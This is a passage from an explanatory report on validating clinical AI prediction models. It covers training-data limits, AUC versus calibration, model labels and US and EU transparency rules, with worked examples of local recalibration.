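Clinicians can see from the inclusion and exclusion criteria which patients the developers did not study. One clinician in Mingels and colleagues' study imagined a model that does not apply to pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30, and thought that users would forget such limits in daily practice.

Some exclusions don't appear in any list of criteria. The heart pump registry contained only people who had received a pump, so hospitals had already judged them all suitable. One physician pointed out that a model trained on them cannot predict what happens to a patient who does not get a pump. Suppose the model gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving a year with one. The case for surgery is strong if similar patients without a pump have a 30% chance, and weak if they have a 75% chance. For a patient whom most hospitals would have turned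 down, even the 80% may be too high.

A patient can meet the criteria for a model and still differ from most of the patients it was trained on. A 79-year-old qualifies for a model meant for adults up to 80, but its training data may include only a handful of patients over 75.

The data can also leave out important facts about the patients it includes. The Danish model used questionnaire scores and background details but not what patients had written in their own words, and all five psychologists considered this a serious limitation. One said an application could look like clear-cut depression from the scores and still be "a clear rejection" once they had read the text.

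The screen showed the model's uncertainty with violin plots, which are mirrored curves that are widest at the most likely values. The psychologists read the plots well, although they often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty". A compact plot means only that the model's uncertainty is low given the questionnaire answers. It doesn't account for anything the patient wrote, because the model didn't have that text.

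### How many patients, and how many of each kind

Clinicians often treat the number of patients behind a model as a sign of its quality. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted to use this number to estimate how good a model was. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, heard something similar from 22 US clinicians about the VOCAL-Penn score. This calculator estimates the risk of death or worsening liver disease after surgery in people with cirrhosis. One participant said many of their colleagues had accepted the score once they understood "the magnitude of patients" behind it.

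A larger dataset reduces random error, but it doesn't correct wrong labels or add the kinds of patients that the developers never included. The data behind the VOCAL-Penn score came from US veterans' hospitals, and some of the clinicians worried that women were underrepresented.

A large test set can also include very few patients from a particular subgroup. Suppose developers test the pneumonia software on 100,000 X-rays, of which 500 are of children and 50 of those show pneumonia. If the software finds 45 of the 50, its detection rate in children is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, and adding X-rays of another 100,000 adults would not narrow it.

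The balance of the data matters as well as its size. Clinicians in Mingels and colleagues' study considered "class imbalance" very important, but the term is ambiguous. Developers usually mean that one outcome is much more common than another, such as 50 pneumonias in 1,000 X-rays. One clinician took it to mean the mix of patients. If everyone in the data had N1 cancer, a category for how far cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, the model might not suit someone with N2. A developer who reports only the balance of outcomes would not address this concern.

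An even balance isn't always desirable either. Developers sometimes discard cases without the disease so that half of the training examples have it. Unless they correct the probabilities afterwards, a patient whom such a model scores at 80% would have only about a 17% chance of pneumonia at the clinic where 5% of patients have it.

### Performance measures tied to a decision

Developers often summarise a model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the Dutch clinicians objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be bad if its sensitivity and specificity don't suit the question. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model detects, and specificity is the share of patients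 without it that the model correctly clears.

Suppose two systems label the X-rays of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia, as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Both systems have an AUC of 0.88, which for a system with only two outputs is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 96% |
| Missed pneumonias | 8 | 40 |
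| False alarms | 160 | 32 |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 168 | 72 |
| Total harm if a miss is nine times as bad | 232 | 392 |

The AUC can't help either clinician choose between A and B. The emergency physician, who weighs a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, should choose A, and the radiologist, who weighs the two errors equally, should choose B.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. If a developer halved every probability the software gave, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that the predicted outcome occurs in about 80% of patients given an 80% probability, so clinicians who want to act on the probabilities need a separate check of calibration.

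One of the heart pump physicians asked instead for predictive values, the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. These are closer to what a clinician needs to know, but they depend on how common the disease is. A pneumonia result from system A is correct 55% of the time if 20% of patients have the disease, but only 20% of the time if 5% have it. A predictive value from a hospital can therefore mislead a clinician in general practice.

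Clinicians also wanted to know when a model was good enough to act on, but they disagreed about the threshold. Some of the heart pump physicians required about 70% accuracy and others about 90%, and some set a higher threshold for deciding whether to implant the pump than for managing complications afterwards. These figures mix different measures, and an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that a model is right about 70% of patients.

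Comparing a model with the method it would replace is more useful than applying the same pass mark to every model. One user of the VOCAL-Penn score trusted it because it was more accurate than the older Mayo score. But a model can look good in such a comparison because the alternative is poor. Khan and colleagues note that the Mayo score tends to overestimate deaths now that surgery is safer, so a newer tool could be more accurate than the Mayo score without being accurate enough for every decision.

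### Evidence from other hospitals

A model can do well at the hospital that supplied its data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, such as a particular scanner or referral policy. External validation means testing the model on patients from other places or periods. One VOCAL-Penn user said that seeing the score validated in other health systems had made them more confident in using it. In Rahman's study, nine of the 14 intensive care clinicians said that evidence and clinical usefulness affected their trust. One doctor would trust a system sooner if someone showed that it outperformed clinicians in a hospital like the doctor's own, with similar electronic records.

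"Externally validated" means only that someone tested the model on outside data. The model may have done badly, or the test hospital may have been much like the one where the model was developed. The VOCAL-Penn score had passed tests in several health systems, but clinicians still wanted more evidence on women. A useful summary therefore states where and when the test took place, who the patients were and how much performance changed. Even a summary with these details can't replace testing the model on patients at the hospital that will use it.

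Some clinicians would rather leave these questions to others. About a third of those Röber and colleagues asked about trust said they automatically trust a device once it is tested, certified and approved, as they do laboratory equipment. Some heart pump physicians looked for publication in a respected journal or the approval of colleagues. Relying on others saves time, and few clinicians could check a model themselves. But a certificate or a colleague's approval doesn't show whether the evidence applies to the patient being treated.

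The VOCAL-Penn interviews can't show how much external validation contributed to the score's success. Fifteen of the 22 participants were liver specialists, 18 already knew the score, and the interviewers work at the University of Pennsylvania, the "Penn" in its name. Participants also wanted a result in under a minute, and that speed may matter more for daily use than evidence of accuracy.

### Limits, locks and pop-ups

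If a model's limits are stated specifically, clinicians know when to disregard its estimate. Mingels and colleagues describe the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. People used it to help choose a patient's first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A statement that the tool was only for patients who had finished treatment might have stopped them, but a general warning to "interpret results with caution" probably would not have.

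The AI experts said developers often describe limits too vaguely, partly because people without clinical training struggle to judge which limits are critical. They wanted to write the warnings with clinicians, and suggested watching people use a prototype to find unanticipated misuses.

They also thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside its scope, but some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves. One argued that age limits mean little because some people in their 60s function like 80-year-olds and some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests.

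This clinician may be right about the patient but still wrong to use the model. If the developers included nobody over 70, they have no evidence of how the model performs for a 72-year-old, however fit. But locking the model at 70 means treating a 71-year-old as completely different from a 70-year-old. A developer could block uses that make no sense, as with INFLUENCE, and only warn about borderline patients, but nobody in these interviews tested that arrangement. A lock is also a form of abstention, so clinicians might take the missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

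Pop-up warnings leave the decision to the clinician, but clinicians were divided on these too. Some expected people to tire of them or close them without reading them.

The Danish psychologists limited what the model could decide rather than which patients it could assess. They would let it send clear cases straight to an interview, provided it took suicide risk into account first. One was less hesitant about automatic decisions as long as the model "confirms and does not reject". This rule limits the harm of a wrong answer, and nobody has to know in advance which patients the model will get wrong.

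### Where technical and clinical priorities differ

*Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 49 people from five EU-funded projects. It classed 30 as technical and 19 as clinical, based on their project roles.

| Response | Technical | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable models are more trustworthy | 67% | 84% |
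| Transparent, traceable data and models are more trustworthy | 77% | 58% |
| Usually test on new external data when possible | 87% | 53% |
| Assess and report bias in the dataset | 93% | 68% |

Seven of the 19 clinical respondents never performed external validation, even though clinicians who use AI often ask for it. Some may have left this work to technical colleagues, but the result still suggests that having clinicians on a development team doesn't ensure external validation.

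The groups also handled small datasets differently. For datasets of fewer than 200 patients, the clinical group most often chose to train on 80% of the patients and test once on the rest. That leaves fewer than 40 patients for the test, so a few unusual cases could change the result. Most technical respondents preferred cross-validation, which repeats the split until every patient has been in a test set. This uses the data better, but it still can't show how the model performs in another hospital.

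The clinical group preferred explainability, while the heart pump physicians were more interested in data sources. These findings may not conflict, because respondents could choose several answers, and many heart pump physicians also wanted to know which patient characteristics had driven an estimate, especially when it contradicted their own judgement. The survey can't settle the matter, because it is so small that each clinical respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and all respondents already worked on AI.

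### What patients and the public ask

Rainey and colleagues interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland about using AI to detect lung cancer. Both groups wanted proof that the AI worked, but for different reasons. The clinicians knew they would be responsible for the final decision and asked what data the developers had used to train the model. The public trusted clinicians to choose suitable tools, as long as a person checked the results.

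Members of the public wanted some figures. One said that people should know if an AI had read 10,000 scans without a mistake. That record would mean its error rate on similar scans was probably below 3 in 10,000. It would not show how the AI performs on scans from a different machine or on a rarer kind of tumour, which the clinicians' question about training data addresses.

Patients in other studies also linked AI closely to their doctors. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about a system that uses routine health records to rule out heart disease. Participants saw it more as a support for doctors than as an independent decision-maker, and eight cardiologists and 12 patients said it could clarify or verify the physician's analysis. In *Patient Perspectives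 on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), patients based their trust in AI partly on earlier good experiences with health professionals, and one mentioned successful operations on his hernia, knee and shoulder.

A patient's successful knee operation is weak evidence about a cancer model's training data. Patients can reasonably rely on a doctor's judgement of the model only if the doctor has the information to judge it and notices its mistakes. The experiments with wrong advice showed that doctors often miss such mistakes, so telling patients that "a doctor checks every result" could reassure them too much.

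Patients can also spot information that a model lacks. One of the heart pump patients said that many such assessments ignore diabetes and exercise, and others doubted that a model could account for their determination to follow medical advice. A plain-language list of the information the model has about the patient would probably help more than an AUC. It would show whether diabetes and exercise were included, and it might prompt the patient to mention something important.

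The patients in these studies were not typical. Rainey and colleagues' participants had volunteered after completing a survey on the same subject, and the seven members of the public included a retired doctor and someone who used AI at work. Seventeen of the 18 heart pump patients already had a pump, so they were not facing the decision the model was meant to inform. Still, concern about reliability seems widespread. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026), a review of interview research, found it in 11 studies.

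### Whether the information changes what clinicians do

The eight interview studies described here included 97 clinicians, many of whom had volunteered or were recruited through the researchers' professional contacts. The studies' findings are similar enough to suggest that clinicians interested in AI want to know about a model's data and validation, but they don't show that clinicians would read this information or act on it. Many of the Dutch clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have enough time to read about a model.

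The Danish psychologists' behaviour also differed from their stated standards. They said future use of the model should depend on evidence of its validity, but they came to trust it during the session without seeing any. One adopted its suggestion early for a patient they were unsure about. Another trusted the model more because it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". In Rahman's study, 12 of the 14 clinicians linked trust to whether the system matched their own thinking, while nine mentioned evidence and usefulness.

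*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the effect of validation figures. The participants were 121 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each judged from symptoms and a photograph whether eight patients had strep throat. For the first four patients, they saw the Centor score, a familiar rule that estimates the probability of strep from age and symptoms. For the other four, they saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with one of three kinds of supporting information. One group saw performance figures such as sensitivity and specificity, another saw how much each visible sign had contributed to the diagnosis, and the third saw similar cases.

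| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with contributing signs | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Diagnoses that matched the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians who saw the performance figures trusted the AI less than the Centor score (p < 0.001) but agreed with the AI more often. The trial can't show whether the figures lowered trust, because no group saw the AI without supporting information. Trust was just as low among clinicians who saw the contributing signs but no performance figures, and the three AI groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.59). Clinicians may have preferred a rule they knew to an unfamiliar AI. The Centor score was also always shown before the AI, and with different patients.

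The increase in agreement is also hard to interpret. The AI stated "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave patients with strep only an 11% to 17% probability of having it. The researchers counted clinicians as agreeing with the score if they answered "positive" for those patients. But a clinician who reads "15%" and must choose one answer should choose "negative", so much of the apparent disagreement may have come from clinicians reading the score correctly.

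The extra referrals may also have been sensible. The screen showed the AI's performance figures beside those of the rapid strep test, which could have reminded clinicians that they had another way to check. The AI was always right, so there were no errors for the referrals to catch, but they might catch some with a real system.

Whether lower trust is a good result depends on how good the model is, so trust alone can't show whether performance figures help. Because the figures are the same for every patient, they can help a clinician decide how much to rely on the system in general, but not which of its answers to doubt. Clinicians may not use the figures even for that general judgment. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew how accurate their AI was and still gave its advice little weight.

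A description of the training patients might do more, because a clinician can compare it with each new patient. None of these studies tested this, which would require giving clinicians the same AI with and without the description and including some patients who don't fit it. If the description works, clinicians who have it should rely on the AI less for those patients and no less for the others. Developers should still provide the description, because clinicians can't judge whether a model suits a patient without it, but they shouldn't assume that it will prevent misplaced trust.

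## Putting that information into model labels, and what the rules require

A description of the training patients usually goes in a model label, a short document for users that covers the model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. Developers can choose from several formats, each written for a different reader.

Google introduced Model Cards, which describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance in a page or two. They are meant mainly for other developers and give little guidance on what to do with an output in a clinic. Sendak and colleagues reworked the idea for clinicians as Model Facts, borrowing from the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks to patients. Model Facts add instructions on when to use the model's output and when not to. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for researchers writing journal papers about building, testing or updating a prediction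 model. It covers much more detail, including who the researchers left out of the data.

Mingels and colleagues showed their Dutch clinicians and AI experts the same model in all three formats. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the Model Card least, but considered no format sufficient alone. Model Facts lacked the number of patients, the inclusion and exclusion criteria and the balance of the data. The TRIPOD-AI example had all of these and looked like a journal paper, which clinicians are used to reading. But some participants said they might as well read the whole paper, and clinicians found the example's section on class imbalance too technical. One clinician would choose TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for applying the model.

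This ranking is only a rough guide. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, and the researchers gave each one a different layout (bullet points, continuous text or a table), so people may have been judging the layout. People may also like a format without understanding it. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the table of performance figures in Model Facts.

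### A label in layers

Participants wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail on request. Here is how that could look for an invented model that estimates, when an adult arrives on a ward, the chance of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in the next two days. The task expert is an intensive care physician.

| Layer and reader | Lines on the label |
|---|---|
| Beside every estimate, for the ward nurse | Alert at 10% or more. Of 5 patients with an alert, 1 develops sepsis. |
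| | No alert does not rule out sepsis. The model misses 1 case in 4. |
| | Not for pregnant patients or anyone under 18. |
| | Blood lactate not measured, so this estimate is less reliable. |
| One click away, for the task expert | Built on 60,000 admissions to three city hospitals, 2019–2023. Only 2% of patients were over 85. |
| | Tested on 10,000 admissions to two other hospitals in 2024, of whom 300 developed sepsis. |
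| | Found 225 of the 300 (75%, 95% confidence interval 70–80%), with 900 false alarms. |
| | Of 400 patients given about 20%, 60 developed sepsis (15%). |
| | Not yet checked on patients at this hospital. |
| On the patient's information sheet | A computer program uses your test results to help staff notice sepsis early. |
| | It misses some cases and does not know how you feel. If you become confused, breathless or much worse, tell a nurse at once, even if nobody has mentioned an alert. |

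The nurse's figures come from the same test as the expert's. The model raised alerts for 1,125 patients, and 225 of them, or one in five, developed sepsis. The label can't give every buyer the same figure, because it depends on how common sepsis is in their hospital. Where sepsis is half as common, only about one alert in nine would be right, even if the model detected sepsis equally well there.

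The physician needs the calibration line to use the probabilities. A physician who starts treatment at an 18% risk of sepsis would treat a patient shown as 20%, but only 15% of such patients in the test developed sepsis. The physician's layer also covers both meanings of "class imbalance" by giving the number of sepsis cases and the mix of patients.

The lactate warning has to be on the screen because it applies to one patient on one day, so a document written in advance can't contain it. The lines written for the patient describe something the patient can do instead of promising that a doctor checks every result. Nobody has tested this label, so a hospital should try it with its own staff and patients before relying on the wording.

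### The US rule on health record software

For nearly two years, US rules have required much of the information in the expert's layer. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

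The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a summary from an association of health information professionals, lists attributes including the input features, the external validation process, performance measures and update plans. Others cover the training data, the tool's known limits and who paid for the tool. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

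ONC (2024) explained in a guide for developers that the rule covered everything from simple risk calculators to large language models, and gave sepsis models as one example. A hospital that built its own model, or bought one from another company, did not have to fill in the attributes. The record software only had to give the hospital a place to enter them. ONC did not vouch for the quality of any model. Developers attested that they complied, and ONC had no test procedure for checking.

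According to the guide, the software had to make the attributes available to "a limited set of identified users", which could mean a few people in a hospital's IT or safety department. A vendor could comply without showing the attributes to the nurse who received the alert.

ONC has now removed these requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, presents its changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, gives 28 December 2026 as the end date for both the attributes and the risk management duty. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still removed the AI requirements.

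### The FDA's guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the pneumonia software is a device. A model that works from laboratory results might qualify, but only if its purpose also includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, quotes this condition.

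This condition gives developers a reason to write a label. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises what the FDA recommends they tell the clinician:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information the software needs
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including what is not known

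The last item comes closest to a duty to report uncertainty, and the lactate warning would fit it well. But in this list the FDA does not ask for a calibrated probability or for validation at an outside hospital.

It is unclear whether the invented sepsis model would qualify, because sepsis needs fast treatment. The National Law Review reports that the FDA has deleted most of the wording that automatically denied the exclusion to software for time-critical decisions, though one such passage remains. The agency will now consider time pressure when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. This is sensible, because a nurse with six other patients may act on the alert alone even if the whole label is one click away.

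Nonalgorithmic concludes that the federal rule against discrimination is now the only minimum standard for the many tools outside the FDA's device review. This is slightly overstated, since a developer who hides the basis for a tool's recommendation risks losing the tool's exclusion from device review. But the FDA only recommends what is on its list, and it does not review excluded software before a hospital buys it.

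In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that does count as a device. The draft recommends that labelling describe the model's data, performance and limits, and includes an example model card. Such guidance does not bind developers, and the FDA can withdraw it quickly. On 7 January 2026, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

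### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes these duties law. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and information about the training data. The instructions must also help the organisation using the system interpret its output.

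A separate article of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mingels and colleagues cite the Act's related requirement for AI literacy among professional users as a reason to explain models in terms clinicians understand.

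The instructions go to the hospital, and the Act does not require a label beside each output. A provider must state how accurate the system is, but the Act does not explicitly require accuracy figures for outside hospitals or a measure of uncertainty for each patient.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act would apply its requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, to 2 August 2028. A hospital should check the amended text before writing either date into a contract.

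| Rule | Training data | External validation | Uncertainty | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONC's 31 attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Required | Required | Performance measures, but no item for a single patient's uncertainty | A limited set of users the hospital identifies |
| ONC's certification rule after that date | Not required | Not required | Not required | Nobody, unless the hospital asks |
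| FDA guidance on decision support outside the device rules | Recommended, as part of how developers built the algorithm | Validation recommended, not specifically external | "Unknowns" about the patient recommended | The clinician, in the software or its labelling |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Recommended | Description of testing recommended | Precision of performance figures recommended | Users of the device, through its labelling |
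| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required where appropriate | Tested accuracy required, not specifically external | No explicit duty for each patient | The hospital, which must equip the staff who oversee the system |

### Whether anyone reads the label

ONC's case for dropping the attributes is largely that clinicians seldom use them. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

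The Dutch clinicians lacked time to read, which supports the first of these reasons. No experiment has shown that a label makes clinicians rely on a model more appropriately.

The argument about cost is harder to assess. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports expected savings of about $108 million a year from the whole rule. That includes many changes unrelated to AI, so the figure doesn't show what the labels cost.

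Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This argument is strong because ONC had required access only for a limited set of users. Low use by clinicians at the bedside was therefore to be expected, and it is little evidence of whether a purchasing committee needed the labels.

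Having a committee read the full label can also save staff time. If 600 ward staff each spent ten minutes reading the label for one model, that would take 100 hours in total. Six committee members spending two hours each would take 12. But the committee can't know in advance that a particular patient is pregnant or has no lactate result, so the nurse still needs to see a few lines of the label.

Voluntary disclosure may not fill the gap. Mingels and colleagues say that AI developers' adherence to reporting standards is inadequate overall, and that the reports developers do write are often too technical for clinicians.

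Some facts about AI systems become public only when someone investigates. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They concern a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce these demands.

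The Texas pilot produced figures that a label written before launch could not have contained. The AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about those 22, because a cautious system might approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. The pilot also concerned payment rather than diagnosis.

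Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and keep their own records of the alerts staff override. A large hospital can probably insist on these terms, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The attributes leave out two lines from the sepsis label, which any buyer should ask for separately: how often patients given a certain probability developed the condition, and what the screen shows when an important measurement is missing.

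## Checking the model's probabilities on local patients

A vendor can report how often patients given a certain probability developed the condition, but only for the patients in its own test. A hospital's patients may be older, healthier or X-rayed for different reasons, so a hospital that wants to act on the probabilities has to compare them with what happens to its own patients. This takes five steps, some of which depend on knowledge that statisticians don't have.

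| Step | What a clinician decides | What a statistician decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision and its threshold | Which action follows, and at what risk it is worthwhile | Whether enough predictions fall near the threshold to test it |
| 2. Collect local cases with outcomes | Who counts as having the disease | How many cases to collect, and how to handle missing data |
| 3. Compare predicted with observed risk | Which errors would change a patient's care | Which measures to calculate, and how precise they are |
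| 4. Check subgroups | Which groups might differ, and why | Whether chance could explain a difference |
| 5. Accept, adjust or reject | Whether the remaining errors are tolerable | Which correction the data can support |

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed instructions for the statistical work, which is the same for AI as for older kinds of model. It advises choosing the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients. Otherwise a hospital could pick whichever threshold makes the software look best.

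### The decision and the cases

Suppose a hospital wants to use the pneumonia software to decide who gets a CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail than an X-ray but costs more and involves more radiation. Its physicians consider one missed pneumonia as bad as three needless scans. The threshold for scanning is therefore a 25% risk, because among four patients at that risk, on average one has pneumonia and three would be scanned needlessly.

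The hospital then runs the software on 1,000 consecutive patients, without showing anyone the output, and finds out which of them had pneumonia. Establishing who had it is difficult. If the hospital counts only pneumonias confirmed by a CT scan, every patient who never had a scan will count as not having pneumonia, and the software will seem to overestimate. Experts also disagree about the diagnosis. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. It might be better to have two physicians review each patient's full record some weeks later, without seeing the software's output.

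### Comparing predicted with observed risk

Here are invented results for the 1,000 patients. Real software would display many different percentages, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Displayed probability | Patients | Pneumonias predicted | Pneumonias observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 16 | 8% |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 44 | 18% |
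| 50% | 150 | 75 | 50 | 33% |
| All (average 20%) | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 12% |

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted, here 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk. With 120 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.7, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

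Multiplying every displayed probability by 0.6 would be a crude correction. It fails in the other direction, since a ratio of 1.5 would turn an 80% risk into 120%. Statisticians avoid this by working with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The hospital can estimate the correction from the two averages:

shift = ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) − ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) = −1.99 + 1.39 ≈ −0.61

Adding −0.61 to a patient's log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.55. A displayed probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, which the correction lowers to 0.23, or a probability of about 19%. At the 25% threshold, this patient would get a scan based on the displayed figure but not the corrected one. The same is true of anyone with a displayed probability between 25% and about 38%.

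The −0.61 is approximate because it was calculated from only the averages. If the hospital applied it to all 1,000 patients, the corrected probabilities would add up to 129 pneumonias instead of 120. Statistical software finds the exact shift, called the calibration intercept, by adjusting it until the totals match. Here it is −0.70, which turns the 30% into about 18%. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates the risk.

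The calibration slope, ideally 1, measures whether the predictions are too spread out. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which often happens when developers fit a complicated model to too few patients. With a slope of 0.6 and no general shift, a displayed 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 79%, and a displayed 10% to about 21%. In the invented data the slope is 1, because the same shift corrects all four rows.

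A hospital needs both kinds of measure. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack whose ratio was almost perfect, at 1.01, but whose slope was 0.72. It was accurate for most patients but greatly overestimated the risk for those at highest risk. They also tested a model of breast cancer recurrence whose slope was close to 1, but 27% more recurrences happened than it predicted. They recommend always plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk, because sorting patients into ten groups can hide errors. In the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predictions below 20%, where the model was accurate.

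Adjusting a model only for how common the disease is locally can make its probabilities worse. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Calibration*. Researchers developed a model to predict blocked heart arteries using patients of whom 31% had the condition, then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Adjusting for prevalence alone would have raised the probabilities, but the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of only 0.63. Re-estimating the weight of each patient characteristic on the local data improved the calibration.

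### Right order, wrong numbers

The correction does not improve discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients. In the invented data, the AUC is 0.77 both before and after the correction.

The correction still matters a great deal to the patients. Riley and colleagues recommend judging a model by its net benefit, which here is the number of pneumonias found minus one third of the number of needless scans:

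| Policy at the 25% threshold | Scans | Pneumonias found | Needless scans | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan everybody | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | −173 |
| Use the displayed probabilities | 400 | 94 | 306 | −8 |
| Use the corrected probabilities | 150 | 50 | 100 | 17 |

As delivered, the software is slightly worse than scanning nobody. If the physicians are uneasy about the 70 pneumonia cases that the corrected policy leaves unscanned, their actual threshold is probably lower than 25%. At a threshold of 10%, the displayed probabilities would do almost as well as the corrected ones (56 against 60), so the harm from wrong probabilities depends on the decision threshold.

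In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues compare two UK models of heart disease risk that ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

Calibration can also deteriorate while a model still ranks patients by risk about as well as before. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data that Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored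 only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration.

Many researchers don't check their models' probabilities. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of AI that predicts sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

### How little a small subgroup can show

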